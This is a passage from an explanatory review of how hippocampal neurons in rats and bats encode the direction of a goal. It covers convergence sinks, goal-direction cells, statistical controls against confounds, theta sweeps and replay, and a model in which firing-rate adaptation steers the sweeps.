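If the sinks are related to the goal, they should move when it does. On a later day, the rats ran 13 trials to a familiar goal and then learned a new one through easy trials, in which both platforms always led toward the new goal, mixed with unrewarded trials to the old one. Four rats then completed 13 ordinary trials to the new goal, and their sinks were organized around it. The fifth kept going to the old goal, but after several more days of training its sinks were also organized around the new one.

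In the other four rats, 109 of 331 place cells (33%) had a sink before the switch and 81 of 347 (23%) had one afterward. The sinks were closer to the old goal before the switch and to the new goal after it. Most of this change came from cells losing or gaining a sink. Only 28 cells had a sink in both phases, and in 64% of these the sink moved toward the new goal.

That is 18 of the 28 cells, and 28 coin tosses would give 18 or more heads about 9% of the time. The distances are better evidence than the count, because the 28 sinks were significantly closer to the new goal after the switch (p = 0.013). The place fields of the ConSink cells shifted only slightly toward the new goal, and those of the other place cells did not shift toward it. So a cell can keep firing in roughly the same part of the maze while its preferred direction there changes.

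The same rats also foraged for scattered food with all the platforms raised. During foraging, 51 of 394 place cells (13%) had a sink, and the sinks were no denser around the goal of the navigation task than chance would predict. Ormond and O'Keefe think the lack of a single goal is the likely reason, but they point out that the maze also differed, since raising every platform turns it into an open floor.

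The 13% is also far below the 56% that Jercog and colleagues found in foraging mice in 2019. The species, the definition of heading and the statistical tests all differed, so it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* calls those mouse cells "ConSink-like" and proposes that training toward a goal aligns their scattered preferences. Nobody had tested this in the mice, but the rat results fit it.

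Ormond and O'Keefe leave open whether ConSink cells are a distinct type of neuron or whether place cells can switch this tuning on and off. The overlap between conditions suggests that they can switch. Only 13 cells had a sink in both navigation and foraging, and about 16 would be expected if having a sink in one task were independent of having one in the other. Across the goal switch, the overlap was 28 cells, compared with about 27 expected by chance. A fixed class of ConSink cells would have produced much more overlap. False positives would also overlap only by chance, but their sinks would not be expected to cluster around the goal.

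### Choosing between two indirect platforms

On this maze, the platform in the goal's direction is often unavailable, so the rat also needs to know how good the other directions are. Ormond and O'Keefe found that the combined firing rate of the ConSink cells contains this information. It was highest when the rat faced the goal and fell steadily as the rat turned away. If the firing rate in each direction is drawn as the length of an arrow, the arrows form a fan shape, which they call a fantail.

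The rule is to choose whichever of the two available directions has the higher firing rate. Suppose the goal lies at 75 degrees, measured counterclockwise from east, and the six neighbouring platforms lie at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Suppose also that the average ConSink cell fires at 2 spikes per second when the rat faces the goal, and that the rate falls evenly to 1 spike per second as the rat turns to face directly away. These rates are invented, but the real ones follow the same order.

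| Direction of platform | Angle from the goal direction | Firing rate when the rat faces it |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 15° | 1.92 |
| 120° | 45° | 1.75 |
| 0° | 75° | 1.58 |
| 180° | 105° | 1.42 |
| 300° | 135° | 1.25 |
| 240° | 165° | 1.08 |

Suppose the platforms at 0 and 120 degrees rise, neither of which is in the direction of the goal. The firing rate is 1.58 for the platform at 0 degrees and 1.75 for the one at 120 degrees. The rat should step onto the platform with the higher rate, which is the better choice. The same comparison works for any other pair, and the rat never has to calculate an angle.

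However, the firing rate at any moment only reflects the direction the rat is facing. To compare two platforms, the rat would have to look toward each in turn and retain the first firing rate. The scanning on each platform would allow this, and Ormond and O'Keefe describe it as a chance to sample the branches of the fantail. They do not identify what uses the firing rates or how the comparison leads the rat to step onto a platform.

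### Firing before a wrong choice

If rats use the fantail to choose, it should look different before mistakes. Ormond and O'Keefe examined two 4-second periods, one just after the previous choice, before the next platforms began to rise, and one shortly before the rat moved. In both, the ConSink cells fired less in the goal direction before a wrong choice than before a correct one. They were also tuned less strongly to their own sinks, and the peak of the fantail was rotated away from the goal. The difference was already present in the first period, before the rat could know which platforms it would be offered, so it cannot be a reaction to the options.

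The recordings do not establish that the misdirected signal causes wrong choices, although the institute's statement describes it as "leading the animal to make mistakes". Before wrong choices, the rats also spent more time looking away from the goal, as though distracted. Looking away would not by itself lower a firing rate measured per second of facing the goal, but distraction might impair both the hippocampal signal and the rat's judgement, without the poor signal causing the wrong choices.

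Yu and colleagues examined the last 5 seconds before each choice in the same rats. The rats' behaviour did not differ significantly between correct and wrong choices, except that they made more mistakes when they were farther from the goal. After allowing for distance, the goal signal was still weaker before mistakes, but Yu and colleagues measured it in rapid sequences of firing across many place cells, not in the fantail. They propose that such sequences could also produce the ConSink tuning of individual cells.

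## How can tuning to a goal be told apart from tuning to place, heading or habit?

Animals usually move toward their goal, often along the same few routes. Place, heading, direction to the goal and expected reward therefore change together, so a neuron tuned to one can look tuned to all of them.

Suppose a place cell fires at 10 spikes per second inside its field and not at all outside it, whichever way the animal faces. In a 1,000-second recording, the animal spends 100 seconds in the field and faces the goal for 80% of that time, because the field lies on its usual route to the goal. It spends the other 900 seconds elsewhere and faces the goal for 20% of that time.

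| | Time in the field | Time outside | Spikes | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the goal | 80 s | 180 s | 800 | 3.1 per second |
| Facing elsewhere | 20 s | 720 s | 200 | 0.27 per second |

The cell's firing depends only on place, but it seems to fire eleven times as fast when the animal faces the goal. Dividing the number of spikes in each direction by the time spent facing that way doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't correct for where the animal was at the time. With these two bins the mean resultant length is 0.84, far above the minimum of 0.25 that Sarel and colleagues set for a goal-direction cell.

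A neuron tuned to goal direction can just as easily be mistaken for a place cell. If it fired at 10 spikes per second whenever the animal faced the goal, and never otherwise, it would average 8 spikes per second in that same region and 2 elsewhere.

### Shuffled spikes

The usual first check is whether random firing could produce the same tuning. Sarel and colleagues shifted each neuron's spikes in time by a random interval, much as in the time-shift test on the honeycomb maze. They did this 1,000 times and required the real tuning to be sharper than 95% of the shifted versions, which rules out tuning that comes from a few chance bursts.

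This test doesn't rule out the place cell in the table. After a random shift, that cell's 1,000 spikes could fall anywhere along the animal's path, and both rates average 1 per second. The real rates, 3.1 and 0.27 per second, are much further apart. The cell passes because its firing is related to something the animal does, but the test can't identify what.

A stricter shuffle preserves the correlation between the animal's position and its direction, for example by exchanging spikes only between moments when the animal was in the same spot. The shuffled place cell would then show the same elevenfold difference as the real one, so the real cell would no longer stand out. When Carpenter and colleagues applied a stricter shuffle of this kind to data from their foraging rats, very few neurons still appeared to have egocentric tuning.

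Those rats had no goal, so this doesn't show that the bat or honeycomb results are wrong. But an ordinary shuffle is not enough to support a claim of goal tuning, and both studies needed further controls.

### Predicting the tuning from place alone

Robert Muller and colleagues (1994) gave the problem a name, the distributive hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a place cell's apparent directional tuning comes entirely from the uneven way the animal distributes its time over directions in different places. The hypothesis is useful because it makes an exact prediction. For goal bearing, the predicted rate at bearing γ is

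predicted rate(γ) = Σ p(x, y, γ) r(x, y) / Σ p(x, y, γ)

where r(x, y) is the neuron's average rate at a spot, p(x, y, γ) is the share of time that the animal spent at that spot with that bearing, and the sums run over all spots. For the cell in the table, the prediction for facing the goal is (80 × 10 + 180 × 0) / 260, or 3.1 spikes per second. This is exactly the observed rate, so there is no goal tuning left to explain.

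Researchers also use this idea to score head-direction cells. In *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region*, a score near zero means that place tuning and uneven sampling are enough to explain a neuron's directional tuning. Head-direction cells scored significantly higher than grid cells and other neurons.

The prediction has a weakness when the neuron really is tuned to the goal. As the second example showed, such a neuron has a misleading place map, and a prediction based on that map may reproduce some of the goal tuning. Sarel and colleagues therefore made the prediction in both directions. They first assumed that a neuron was a pure place cell and predicted its goal tuning, then assumed that it was purely goal-tuned and predicted its place map. They measured the error of each prediction and divided one by the other:

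goal/place index = error assuming pure place tuning / error assuming pure goal tuning

One of their neurons had errors of 28.1 and 7.6, giving an index of 3.7. Another neuron's tuning curve also seemed to show goal tuning, but its errors were 6.3 and 22.4, giving an index of 0.28. Only neurons with an index above 1 could count as goal-direction cells. The cell in the table would have an index of zero.

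To check the index, Sarel and colleagues simulated 5,625 pure place cells. Each had one smooth, rounded place field and otherwise fired at random. The simulation used the bats' real flight paths from 49 days of recording, so any bias in those paths affected the simulated cells too. The index was below 1 for all 5,625 simulated cells and above 1 for all 58 goal-direction cells.

This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, but the simulated cells varied less than real cells do. They all had the average field size and peak rate of the real place cells, and none had a second field or any tuning to heading. The index also shows only which of two explanations fits better, so a neuron tuned to a third variable could still be classified as tuned to the goal.

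### Splitting the data and balancing it

A simpler control is to calculate the goal tuning separately inside and outside the place field. In the table, the cell fires at 10 spikes per second inside the field and zero outside it, regardless of direction, so the goal tuning disappears.

To compare a neuron's tuning inside and outside its place field, Sarel and colleagues took the area where it fired at more than half its peak rate and added a margin of two 20 cm squares on every side, which kept stray field spikes out of the outside data. Many goal-direction cells preferred a similar bearing inside and outside the field. A single place field can't easily explain that, since most of the spikes outside it should then be unrelated to the goal. Goal-distance cells also tended to prefer the same distance inside and outside their fields. But the method needs enough spikes outside the field, and it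 treats the whole field as one place. If a neuron fires more on one side of its field and the animal usually crosses that side facing the goal, some false goal tuning remains.

Another remedy is to discard data until what remains has the animal facing each way for equal time at each place. For the cell in the table, this means keeping 20 seconds in each direction inside the field and 180 seconds in each direction outside. Each direction then has 200 spikes in 200 seconds, a rate of 1 per second, but 600 of the original 1,000 seconds have been discarded.

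Ormond and O'Keefe used a version of this to check the convergence sinks. On each platform, they randomly removed spikes from the directions the rat had faced more often, and they repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times for each cell. This works because the rats look around on each platform. On an ordinary track, an animal hardly ever faces away from the goal, so there would be almost no data from those directions to balance against the rest.

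### Models with several variables

Nested linear-nonlinear Poisson models compare several explanations at once and use all the data. Such a model predicts a neuron's firing rate λ in each short time window:

λ(t) = exp[w₁ · x₁(t) + w₂ · x₂(t) + …]

Each x represents one variable, such as position or goal bearing, as a list of bins, with a 1 for the bin containing the current value and a 0 for the rest. Each w holds a weight for every bin. The weighted sum is the linear part of the model. The exponential is the nonlinear part, which keeps the rate above zero and makes the variables' effects multiply, so if facing the goal doubles a neuron's rate in one place, it doubles the rate in every place. The model treats the spike count in each time window as a random draw from a Poisson distribution with the predicted average.

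The models are nested, meaning that each smaller one is a special case of a larger one. A larger model always fits the data it was trained on at least as well, so researchers have to compare models on other data. Ormond and O'Keefe divided each recording into ten parts, fitted each model to nine, and scored its predictions on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been the test once. The score was the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed spikes are under the model. They kept the simplest model that predicted the spikes significantly better than both a constant firing rate and any model with fewer variables.

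For the cell in the table, a model with only place beats a constant rate by 3.32 bits per spike, and a model with only facing direction beats it by 0.92. Facing direction would look like a real effect if tested alone, but adding it to the place model gains nothing, so the procedure keeps place and drops direction. However, the procedure can't select a variable that nobody listed, and it may attribute that variable's effect to whichever listed variable is most correlated with it.

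### Trying other points as the goal

A neuron with real egocentric tuning could still be tuned to something near the goal, and none of these methods rules that out. In the bats, the average tuning was sharper for the true goal than for any other point in the room, which is evidence against tuning to a door, a corner or a camera.

In the main experiment, however, the goal was at the centre of the room. Ormond and O'Keefe note that earlier studies found neurons tuned to the centre of an enclosure, and that tuning to the walls can look like tuning to the centre. A map of tuning strength would peak in the middle whether a cell was tuned to the goal, the centre or the walls. Moving the goal separates goal tuning from the other two. However, 10 of the 31 cells tuned to the central goal were also tuned to that spot when the goal was behind the curtain, so they could be tuned to the centre or the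 walls. The third bat contributed to the 58 goal-direction cells but never had a session with only the hidden goal, so its cells could not be checked this way.

### How well do the bat results hold up?

The case against pure place tuning is stronger than the case against heading tuning. Sarel and colleagues repeated the two-way prediction with heading instead of place, and goal bearing gave the smaller error for 41 of the 58 cells, while heading did for the other 17. This comparison was not one of the criteria for a goal-direction cell, so the 17 stayed in the count. Without them, goal-direction cells would make up 13% of recorded neurons instead of 19%. Excluding them may be too strict, because a neuron can be tuned to both, and most of the 58 kept a similar preferred bearing whether or not the bat was flying near the neuron's preferred heading.

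Moving the goal is not a fully decisive test, because the bat's habits may change along with the goal. If the animal in the table stopped using its old route and faced the old goal for only 20% of its time in the field, both apparent rates would become 1 per second, and the place cell would seem to have lost its goal tuning. To rule out effects of behaviour, Sarel and colleagues took each cell's tuning in one session and simulated its spikes along the paths of the other session. The simulated spikes reproduced the tuning well, so the bats' new paths would have revealed any remaining goal tuning. But the simulation assumes that the original tuning was real, so it cannot exclude the place cell here, whereas the goal/place index does.

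The selection of cells is also a problem, because the researchers picked cells that were strongly tuned while the goal was present, and some of that strength was luck. Such cells would look weaker in another session even if nothing had changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Sarel and colleagues reasoned that if this effect explained the weaker tuning, the most sharply tuned cells should lose the most. They found no significant correlation between initial tuning and its loss, but for the central goal the correlation was 0.31 with p = 0.0503, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to be reassuring.

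The sessions in which the hidden goal came back allow a cleaner comparison, because the goal was the same both times. Sarel and colleagues describe the tuning as conserved, but only three of the eight hidden-goal cells with three sessions met all the criteria both times. A cell can evidently miss a threshold even when the goal hasn't changed. This weakens the claim that 81% of the cells were tuned to only one goal, since some of them may have narrowly failed the criteria for the other. The average drop in tuning when the goal was absent is better evidence than the count, although selection affects it too.

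Expectation of reward could explain the goal-distance cells that peak near the platform, and also some of the cells that fire most with the goal straight ahead. It can't explain neurons that fire most with the goal behind the bat or to one side. It also doesn't fit tuning that is present well before landing, because a signal of imminent reward should build up toward landing.

All of these controls leave open a different reward explanation, which is that the neurons may signal the bearing of a place the bat associates with food and rest, whether or not the bat is currently trying to get there. Giving the bat a choice of goals would help test this, as would requiring it to land on a platform where it gets no food.

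### How well do the convergence sinks hold up?

The search for a sink tries 986 points and picks the best, which makes a false positive more likely. Even ten independent tests at a 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The 986 tests are not independent, because neighbouring points give similar results, but the risk remains. Ormond and O'Keefe allowed for it in their first test by also picking the best point for the shuffled data.

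That test has another weakness. Place cells often fire in bursts, so 20 spikes may come from a single moment when the rat faced one way. Shuffling the head directions gives those spikes unrelated directions, so the shuffled data show weaker tuning than a bursty neuron could show by chance. The second test, which shifts the spikes in time, keeps the bursts together. But it recalculates the tuning only at the sink already chosen for the real data, instead of finding the best sink for the shifted data.

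A cell had to pass both tests, but neither test handles both problems. Shifting the spikes in time and then repeating the full search would handle both. Until someone does that, the figure of 31% of place cells with a sink may be somewhat too high. The analysis that averages each burst into one data point is partly reassuring. For the 15 cells that passed both with and without this averaging, the sinks found by the two analyses were about 10 cm apart, compared with 85 cm for sinks from different cells.

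A cell that fires on only a few platforms can also easily have a well-fitting sink. If it fires on two platforms and prefers a different head direction on each, a whole arc of points always fits both platforms perfectly, because the preferred bearing can take any value. With three platforms, one such point often still exists. So for such a cell, a sink mainly shows that the preferred direction changes from place to place. The evidence that this change is related to the goal comes from where the sinks of many cells lie.

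The first shuffle also gives some protection against mistaking allocentric head-direction tuning for tuning to a distant sink. It only reassigns the head directions among the spikes, so a neuron that always prefers north still prefers north afterward. Its apparent tuning to a sink should be about as strong after the shuffle as before, so the neuron should usually fail the test.

In individual cells, though, tuning to a sink can be hard to tell apart from tuning to heading. Suppose a cell fires over a stretch 40 cm wide. If its sink is 1.5 m away, the direction to the sink changes by about 15 degrees across that stretch, the width of one bin in the analysis. Even if the sink is 50 cm away, the direction changes by only about 44 degrees, and treating the cell as a plain head-direction cell would lower its mean resultant length by 2 or 3%. The two kinds of tuning can be clearly told apart only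 in cells that fire across much of the maze. When Ormond and O'Keefe removed the cells most likely to be allocentric, the overall results hardly changed, which suggests that those cells don't drive the results.

The nested models don't settle the question for individual cells either, because they didn't include plain head direction as a variable. Ormond and O'Keefe also located each sink from the whole recording before dividing the recording into ten parts, so the test data had already influenced the choice of sink. Even so, 19 of the 142 cells showed no significant effect of any variable in the models, which the researchers attribute to low firing rates.

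The way the rats scan can also produce false tuning. When a rat on a platform turns north, its head also moves several centimetres north. If a cell's place field lies just north of the platform, the head enters the field only when the rat faces that way. On the platforms around the field, the cell would then fire most when the rat faces the field, and the search would return a sink there. Ormond and O'Keefe corrected for the directions that the rat faced on each platform, but not for the position of its head within the platform. The fields of the ConSink cells clustered around the original goal, so this effect could have helped to place sinks there, although the researchers report that the position of the fields does not explain the clustering. The effect also poorly explains why the sinks gathered around the new goal when the goal moved, because the fields shifted only slightly.

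## Is the goal direction carried by single cells or by sequences across many cells?

Researchers found the goal-direction cells of bats and the convergence sinks of rats by averaging each neuron's firing over many minutes. This averaging loses the order in which neurons fire within a fraction of a second, so it would miss a goal coded as the end of a sequence. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, calls how the goal is coded one of the longest-standing puzzles in hippocampal navigation and suggests that rapid sequences called theta sweeps may explain it.

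While a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Within each cycle, place cells tend to fire in order, from those with fields at or just behind the rat to those with fields farther ahead. This sequence, called a theta sweep, takes about an eighth of a second. A rat moving at 20 cm per second covers 2.5 cm in that time, but the sweep can cover 25 cm or more.

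### How to read a sweep

Researchers read sweeps with a method called Bayesian decoding. They first measure each place cell's average firing rate at every spot in the maze. Then they take a very short time window, count each cell's spikes, and work out at which spot those counts would be most likely. If the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, the probability of spot x is proportional to

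Π fᵢ(x)^sᵢ × exp[−Δt Σ fᵢ(x)]

where fᵢ(x) is the average rate of cell i at that spot, sᵢ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and Δt is the length of the window. The calculation treats all spots as equally likely beforehand, so the answer can be a place where the rat is not.

Suppose three cells, A, B and C, have their fields at the rat's position, 20 cm north of it and 40 cm north of it, respectively. Each fires at 20 spikes per second in its own field and at 5 in the other two. The rates add up to 30 at every spot, so the exponential term is the same everywhere and the odds depend only on the spikes. If A fires once in the first window, the odds for the three spots are 20 to 5 to 5, so the rat's own position has a probability of 67%. If B fires once in the next window, the best guess moves 20 cm north. If C then fires twice in the third window, the odds for its spot are 400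 to 25 to 25, or 89%. The decoded position has moved 40 cm north while the rat has hardly moved.

Yu and colleagues decoded the rat's position in heavily overlapping windows, each a sixth of a theta cycle long (14 to 28 milliseconds). From each cycle they kept the longest stretch in which the decoded position moved outward, if that stretch lasted at least half the cycle. An arrow from the first point of the stretch to the last gives the sweep's direction and length. Each arrow is a rough estimate because it is based on only about 105 place cells per rat. Even with 200-millisecond windows, the decoded position was typically 13 cm from the rat's true position, so conclusions have to rest on thousands of sweeps.

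### Hints of goals in earlier recordings

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) studied four rats in a 2 m square arena with 36 identical wells in the floor. On alternate trials, chocolate milk was in a home well that changed only from day to day. On the other trials, it was in an unpredictable well. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, lists this work among the studies in which replay, the fast sequences that occur when an animal pauses, favoured paths from the rat's position to a recently learned place. The replayed paths also matched the rat's next path better than the one it had just taken. In some other tasks, though, replay led to a previous goal more often than to the current one.

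The early evidence on theta sweeps was about distance. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sweeps extend farther when a rat is running to a more distant reward. Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, found that sequences extended farther along the path ahead as rats learned where a reward was. But on a track, the path ahead is also the path to the reward, so a sweep toward the goal looks the same as a sweep forward.

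Mazes with a fork seemed more informative. The review *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes sequences of cell activity that alternate between the two paths while a rat hesitates at the choice point, as if the rat were considering each in turn.

*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that reading. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in rats foraging for scattered crumbs, and the sweeps alternated even though there was no fork and nothing to choose between. In 16 rats, the sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the head direction in one theta cycle and to the other side in the next. About 80% of successive triplets went left-right-left or right-left-right, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions. Grid cells swept first, and place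 cells followed about 19 milliseconds later. A separate group of direction-tuned cells in the parasubiculum, an area next to the entorhinal cortex, swung left and right in step with the sweeps.

Vollan and colleagues found no influence of goals on the sweeps, but most of their recordings offered little chance to detect one. On a straight track with a reward at each end, the sweeps still alternated between left and right, extending into space beside the track where the rats had never been. The sweeps also continued during REM sleep. A simple rule that points each sweep where it overlaps least with the preceding ones reproduced the pattern. The researchers considered the stereotyped sweeps of foraging rats inconsistent with a role in goal-oriented navigation, but said that training might align sweeps with paths to a goal.

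Sequences decoded at forks could be misleading, because a decoder that only has a map of the maze's arms must assign every pattern of activity to one of them. A sweep into the empty space left of the stem may therefore be decoded as a sweep down the left arm. The simulations in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* produced this kind of apparent planning. To test whether sweeps follow a goal, researchers need an open area where the animal often faces and moves away from the goal.

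### Sweeps on the honeycomb maze

The honeycomb maze meets these requirements because a rat waiting on a platform turns in every direction. Yu and colleagues took one day of recordings from each of the five rats in the convergence-sink study and extracted 137,651 sweeps. They used the mean resultant length to compare the direction of each sweep with the directions of the goal, the rat's movement and its head.

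The sweeps aligned most strongly with the direction of the goal, less with the direction of movement and only weakly with the direction of the head. The bias toward the goal appeared in all five rats and remained when the researchers statistically removed the effect of movement. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backward, past the rat's position and toward the goal. When it moved sideways relative to the goal, the sweeps advanced little in the direction of movement.

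Five rats are a small sample, and the paper's P values for the comparison of goal, movement and head direction are too low. They correspond to 8 degrees of freedom, but a paired test on five animals has 4. With 4, both differences (goal over movement, and movement over head) would still be significant at the 5% level.

As in the 2015 work, the sweeps were longer when the goal was farther away, so they could in principle signal distance as well as direction. But they were also longer when the rat moved faster and shorter when it moved toward the goal, so using sweep length to measure distance would require correcting for both.

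In the four rats that learned a second goal location, the sweeps pointed more to the new goal than to the old one. The sweeps also aligned more strongly with the goal in the second half of a session than in the first, although the rats were already well trained and did not get measurably better at the task. The convergence sinks similarly drifted toward the goal during a session, as expected given that both results come from the same rats.

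Sweeps were less closely aligned with the goal before wrong choices, which is the weaker goal signal mentioned earlier. Yu and colleagues compared 24,200 sweeps from the waits before correct choices with 7,938 from the waits before incorrect ones. Sweeps were better aligned far from the goal, perhaps because a distant platform covers a narrower range of directions, and the rats also made more of their mistakes there. The researchers therefore corrected for distance, both by regression and by discarding sweeps until the two groups had the same distances, and the difference remained. Sweep length did not differ between the groups.

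Yu and colleagues found no significant relation between sweep direction and the rat's head or movement direction, before or after the sweep, which suggests that the sweeps were not simply plans for the next movement. The rats also could not have been comparing the two platforms, because those had not yet risen. The sweeps therefore appear to signal where the goal is, which a rat could use once it knew its options. However, distraction could explain both the poorer signal and the wrong choice, as it could for the weaker firing of ConSink cells before mistakes.

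### Do the goal-tuned cells produce the sweeps?

About 23% of neurons were tuned to the goal bearing, and these alone might have produced the sweeps. If they fired faster whenever a sweep went toward the goal, the decoded position could shift that way without any coordinated sequence. To test this, Yu and colleagues compared firing rates during sweeps within 45 degrees of the goal direction with those during all other sweeps.

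The ratio was about 1.0 at every phase of theta, including the late phases, when a sweep reaches farthest. It was also about 1.0 for the cells without goal tuning. The place cells did not overrepresent the goal location, which could have biased the decoder toward it. The researchers conclude that the sweeps' direction comes from which cells fire across the population and in what order, not from a few cells firing more.

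This is good evidence against the simplest single-cell explanation. But the average ratio could be 1.0 even if some cells fire more and others fire less. Goal-tuned cells could also influence a sweep through the timing of their spikes, without firing more often.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*. They describe a circuit in which a subpopulation of CA1 cells that encodes the egocentric goal direction (the goal bearing, in the terms used here) helps generate the goal-directed sweeps. A reduction in feedback inhibition, the process by which active cells dampen the activity around them, also contributes. On this account, single cells help cause the sequences, whereas Yu and colleagues treat goal tuning in single cells largely as a consequence of the sequences.

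### The same question in an open arena

Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pfeiffer and Foster's home-well recordings, using 85,210 sweeps from four rats. On trials to the home well, sweeps again aligned more closely with the direction of the goal than with the direction of movement. When the rats were searching for a random well, sweeps aligned less closely with the direction of home, and no more closely than with the direction of movement.

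The statistical model behind this comparison also estimates how closely the sweeps align with the goal direction. It uses the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a sweep straight at the goal, −1 for a sweep straight away from it, and zero on average for random sweeps. The estimates are about 0.07 during the random search and 0.16 on the way home. An average of 0.16 is what you would get if 58% of the sweeps went directly to the goal and 42% directly away, so a single sweep is a weak guide to the direction of home. At eight sweeps a second, a circuit that averaged them would need several seconds to get even a rough direction. The real sweeps may be better aligned than this, since decoding from a small sample of neurons adds errors.

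Pfeiffer had already looked for goal-directed sweeps in these recordings in 2022 and had not found them. While the rats were moving, the sequences extended farther along their direction of movement as learning progressed, but not toward the home well. But during pauses, the sequences represented the new goal soon after the rats began to learn it.

The two analyses differ in ways that could matter. Because sweeps are short, Pfeiffer expected a bias to appear close to the goal, so he tested sweeps within 25 cm of the home well, when the rat was moving at least 30 degrees off the direct line. Yu and colleagues, however, found the weakest alignment close to the goal on the honeycomb maze. But Pfeiffer's restriction to off-line movement also removes cases where forward and goalward are the same, as they often were in the open arena. Yu and colleagues cite his paper for its method and do not discuss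 the disagreement. Applying Pfeiffer's angular restriction to sweeps farther from the well could settle it. Until then, the honeycomb data are the stronger evidence, and the second maze provides weaker support despite its 85,210 sweeps.

### Replay toward a goal the rat cannot approach directly

Yu and colleagues also examined replay on the honeycomb maze. They looked for bursts of activity while a rat was still and at least 50 cm from the goal, and found 537 in the five rats. The decoded paths tended to run from the rat toward the goal, with positions nearer the goal in the second half of each event. They were longer than theta sweeps and were not aligned with the direction the rat was facing.

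Yu and colleagues propose that theta sweeps establish the paths that replay later follows. The usual explanation, that replay repeats routes the animal has taken, fits poorly here because the maze forces rats to take detours and their movements did not favour the goal direction. Each sweep makes neighbouring place cells fire in quick succession, which could strengthen the connections between them. Replay would then run along these connections, joining several sweeps into one long path. Yu and colleagues did not test this by disrupting the sweeps. Tang and colleagues found that goal-directed sweeps were preferentially replayed in their own rats, which is compatible with the proposal.

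These results contrast with those from bats, in which replay had no particular relation to the next goal. The tasks differed too much to attribute this contrast to species, since the bats could fly wherever they liked, while the rats had to remember one location to be fed. Activity at rest other than replay also differs between destinations. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports CA1 sequences before departure that distinguish where the animal is about to go.

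### A model that steers the sweeps

To explain how a goal could redirect a sweep, Yu and colleagues extended a model of left-right alternation from *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2025). The model is a continuous attractor network with two layers. Connections between the simulated neurons keep activity together in a single bump, which can slide smoothly from one group of neurons to the next.

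The upper layer is a ring of direction cells, each of which prefers one allocentric direction. Cells with similar preferences excite one another and all cells inhibit the rest, so only one stretch of the ring can be strongly active at a time. The activity h of each cell changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + input from the ring − a + heading input + goal input

τₐ da/dt = −a + m f(h)

Here f(h) is the cell's firing rate and a is firing-rate adaptation, a kind of fatigue. When a cell fires, a builds up and pushes its activity down again. The time constant τₐ is about ten times τ, so the fatigue lags behind the firing, and m sets how strong it is. The network then produces a sweep in these steps:

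1. The heading input is strongest for cells that prefer the direction in which the rat is facing. It rises and falls with theta. (The paper's diagram labels this input as movement direction, but the equations use head direction.)
2. The goal input is strongest for cells that prefer the goal direction. It does not vary with theta, so it has the most influence when the heading input is weak.
3. Adaptation keeps the bump from settling. Cells that have just been active tire, and the bump slides off to fresher neighbours. Without a goal input it swings from one side of the heading to the other, which gives the left-right alternation of foraging rats. With a goal input it leans toward the goal direction.
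4. The most active direction cells determine which way to push the lower layer, a flat sheet of place cells with evenly spaced fields.
5. The sheet also has its own bump, which an input from the senses holds at the rat's true position. In each theta cycle the push from the ring grows, drags this bump outward in the ring's direction, and weakens again. The outward movement is the sweep.

In the brain, the ring's signal would reach the place cells through grid cells, but the simulation leaves out the grid cells and connects the ring directly to the place cells. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (Chu et al., 2024) had already shown that adaptation alone can make a bump of activity swing back and forth around its input.

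When Yu and colleagues moved a simulated rat at random, with frequent turns on the spot, the sweeps pointed mainly toward the goal. This result proves little by itself, because the researchers had built the goal direction into the model. The model is valuable for the less obvious effects that follow from it.

A place cell normally fires late in the theta cycle as the rat enters its field and earlier as the rat crosses it, which is called phase precession. If sweeps always go to the goal, this order should reverse when the rat moves away from the goal, because each sweep then reaches the places behind the rat last. The recordings from the five rats showed this reversal, but it was very faint. Pooled over all place cells, the correlation between theta phase and distance travelled was −0.026 when the rat moved toward the goal and 0.007 when it moved away.

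### Convergence sinks without sink cells

Adaptation made many of the model's place cells look like ConSink cells, although nobody had given any of them a preferred bearing.

When a rat moves north, the place cells with fields just behind it have recently fired and are fatigued, while those with fields ahead are not. Each sweep therefore evokes strong responses if the goal is to the north and weak ones if the goal is to the south, because the sweep then runs back over the fatigued cells. As a result, a place cell will fire more when the rat moves toward the goal than when it moves away, even in the same part of the maze.

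Something similar happens when the rat turns on the spot. The model predicts more firing just before the head reaches the goal direction than just after it has passed, and Yu and colleagues found this in the real recordings too. If a rat happens to turn mostly clockwise while it is in a cell's field, that cell's firing will peak with the goal off to one side, by as much as 90 degrees from straight ahead. Cells with fields in different places thus acquire different preferred bearings because of how the rat happened to turn in each field. The simulated cells' convergence sinks clustered around the goal, as Ormond and O'Keefe had found in the rats.

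This means the convergence sinks could be a by-product of goal-directed sweeps, visible when researchers average a cell's firing over a whole session, rather than points that individual cells track. If so, we would not need to explain the scatter of the sinks around the food by what each cell represents. The fantail of firing rates, highest when the rat faces the goal, might also come from these sweeps. A downstream circuit could still use the fantail to choose a platform.

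Yu and colleagues claim only that this mechanism could contribute to ConSink tuning, and the evidence supports little more than that. One of their example simulated cells has a mean resultant length of 0.22, compared with 0.63 for one of the clear examples from the real maze. Comparing two examples is not a fair test, but the model would have to produce tuning as strong as that of the real cells before it could replace the original interpretation. The mechanism also depends on the rat's movements. Ormond and O'Keefe corrected for the directions their rats faced on each platform, but that correction does not account for whether a rat was turning toward the goal or away from it. Splitting each ConSink cell's data by turning direction would show how much of its tuning remains.

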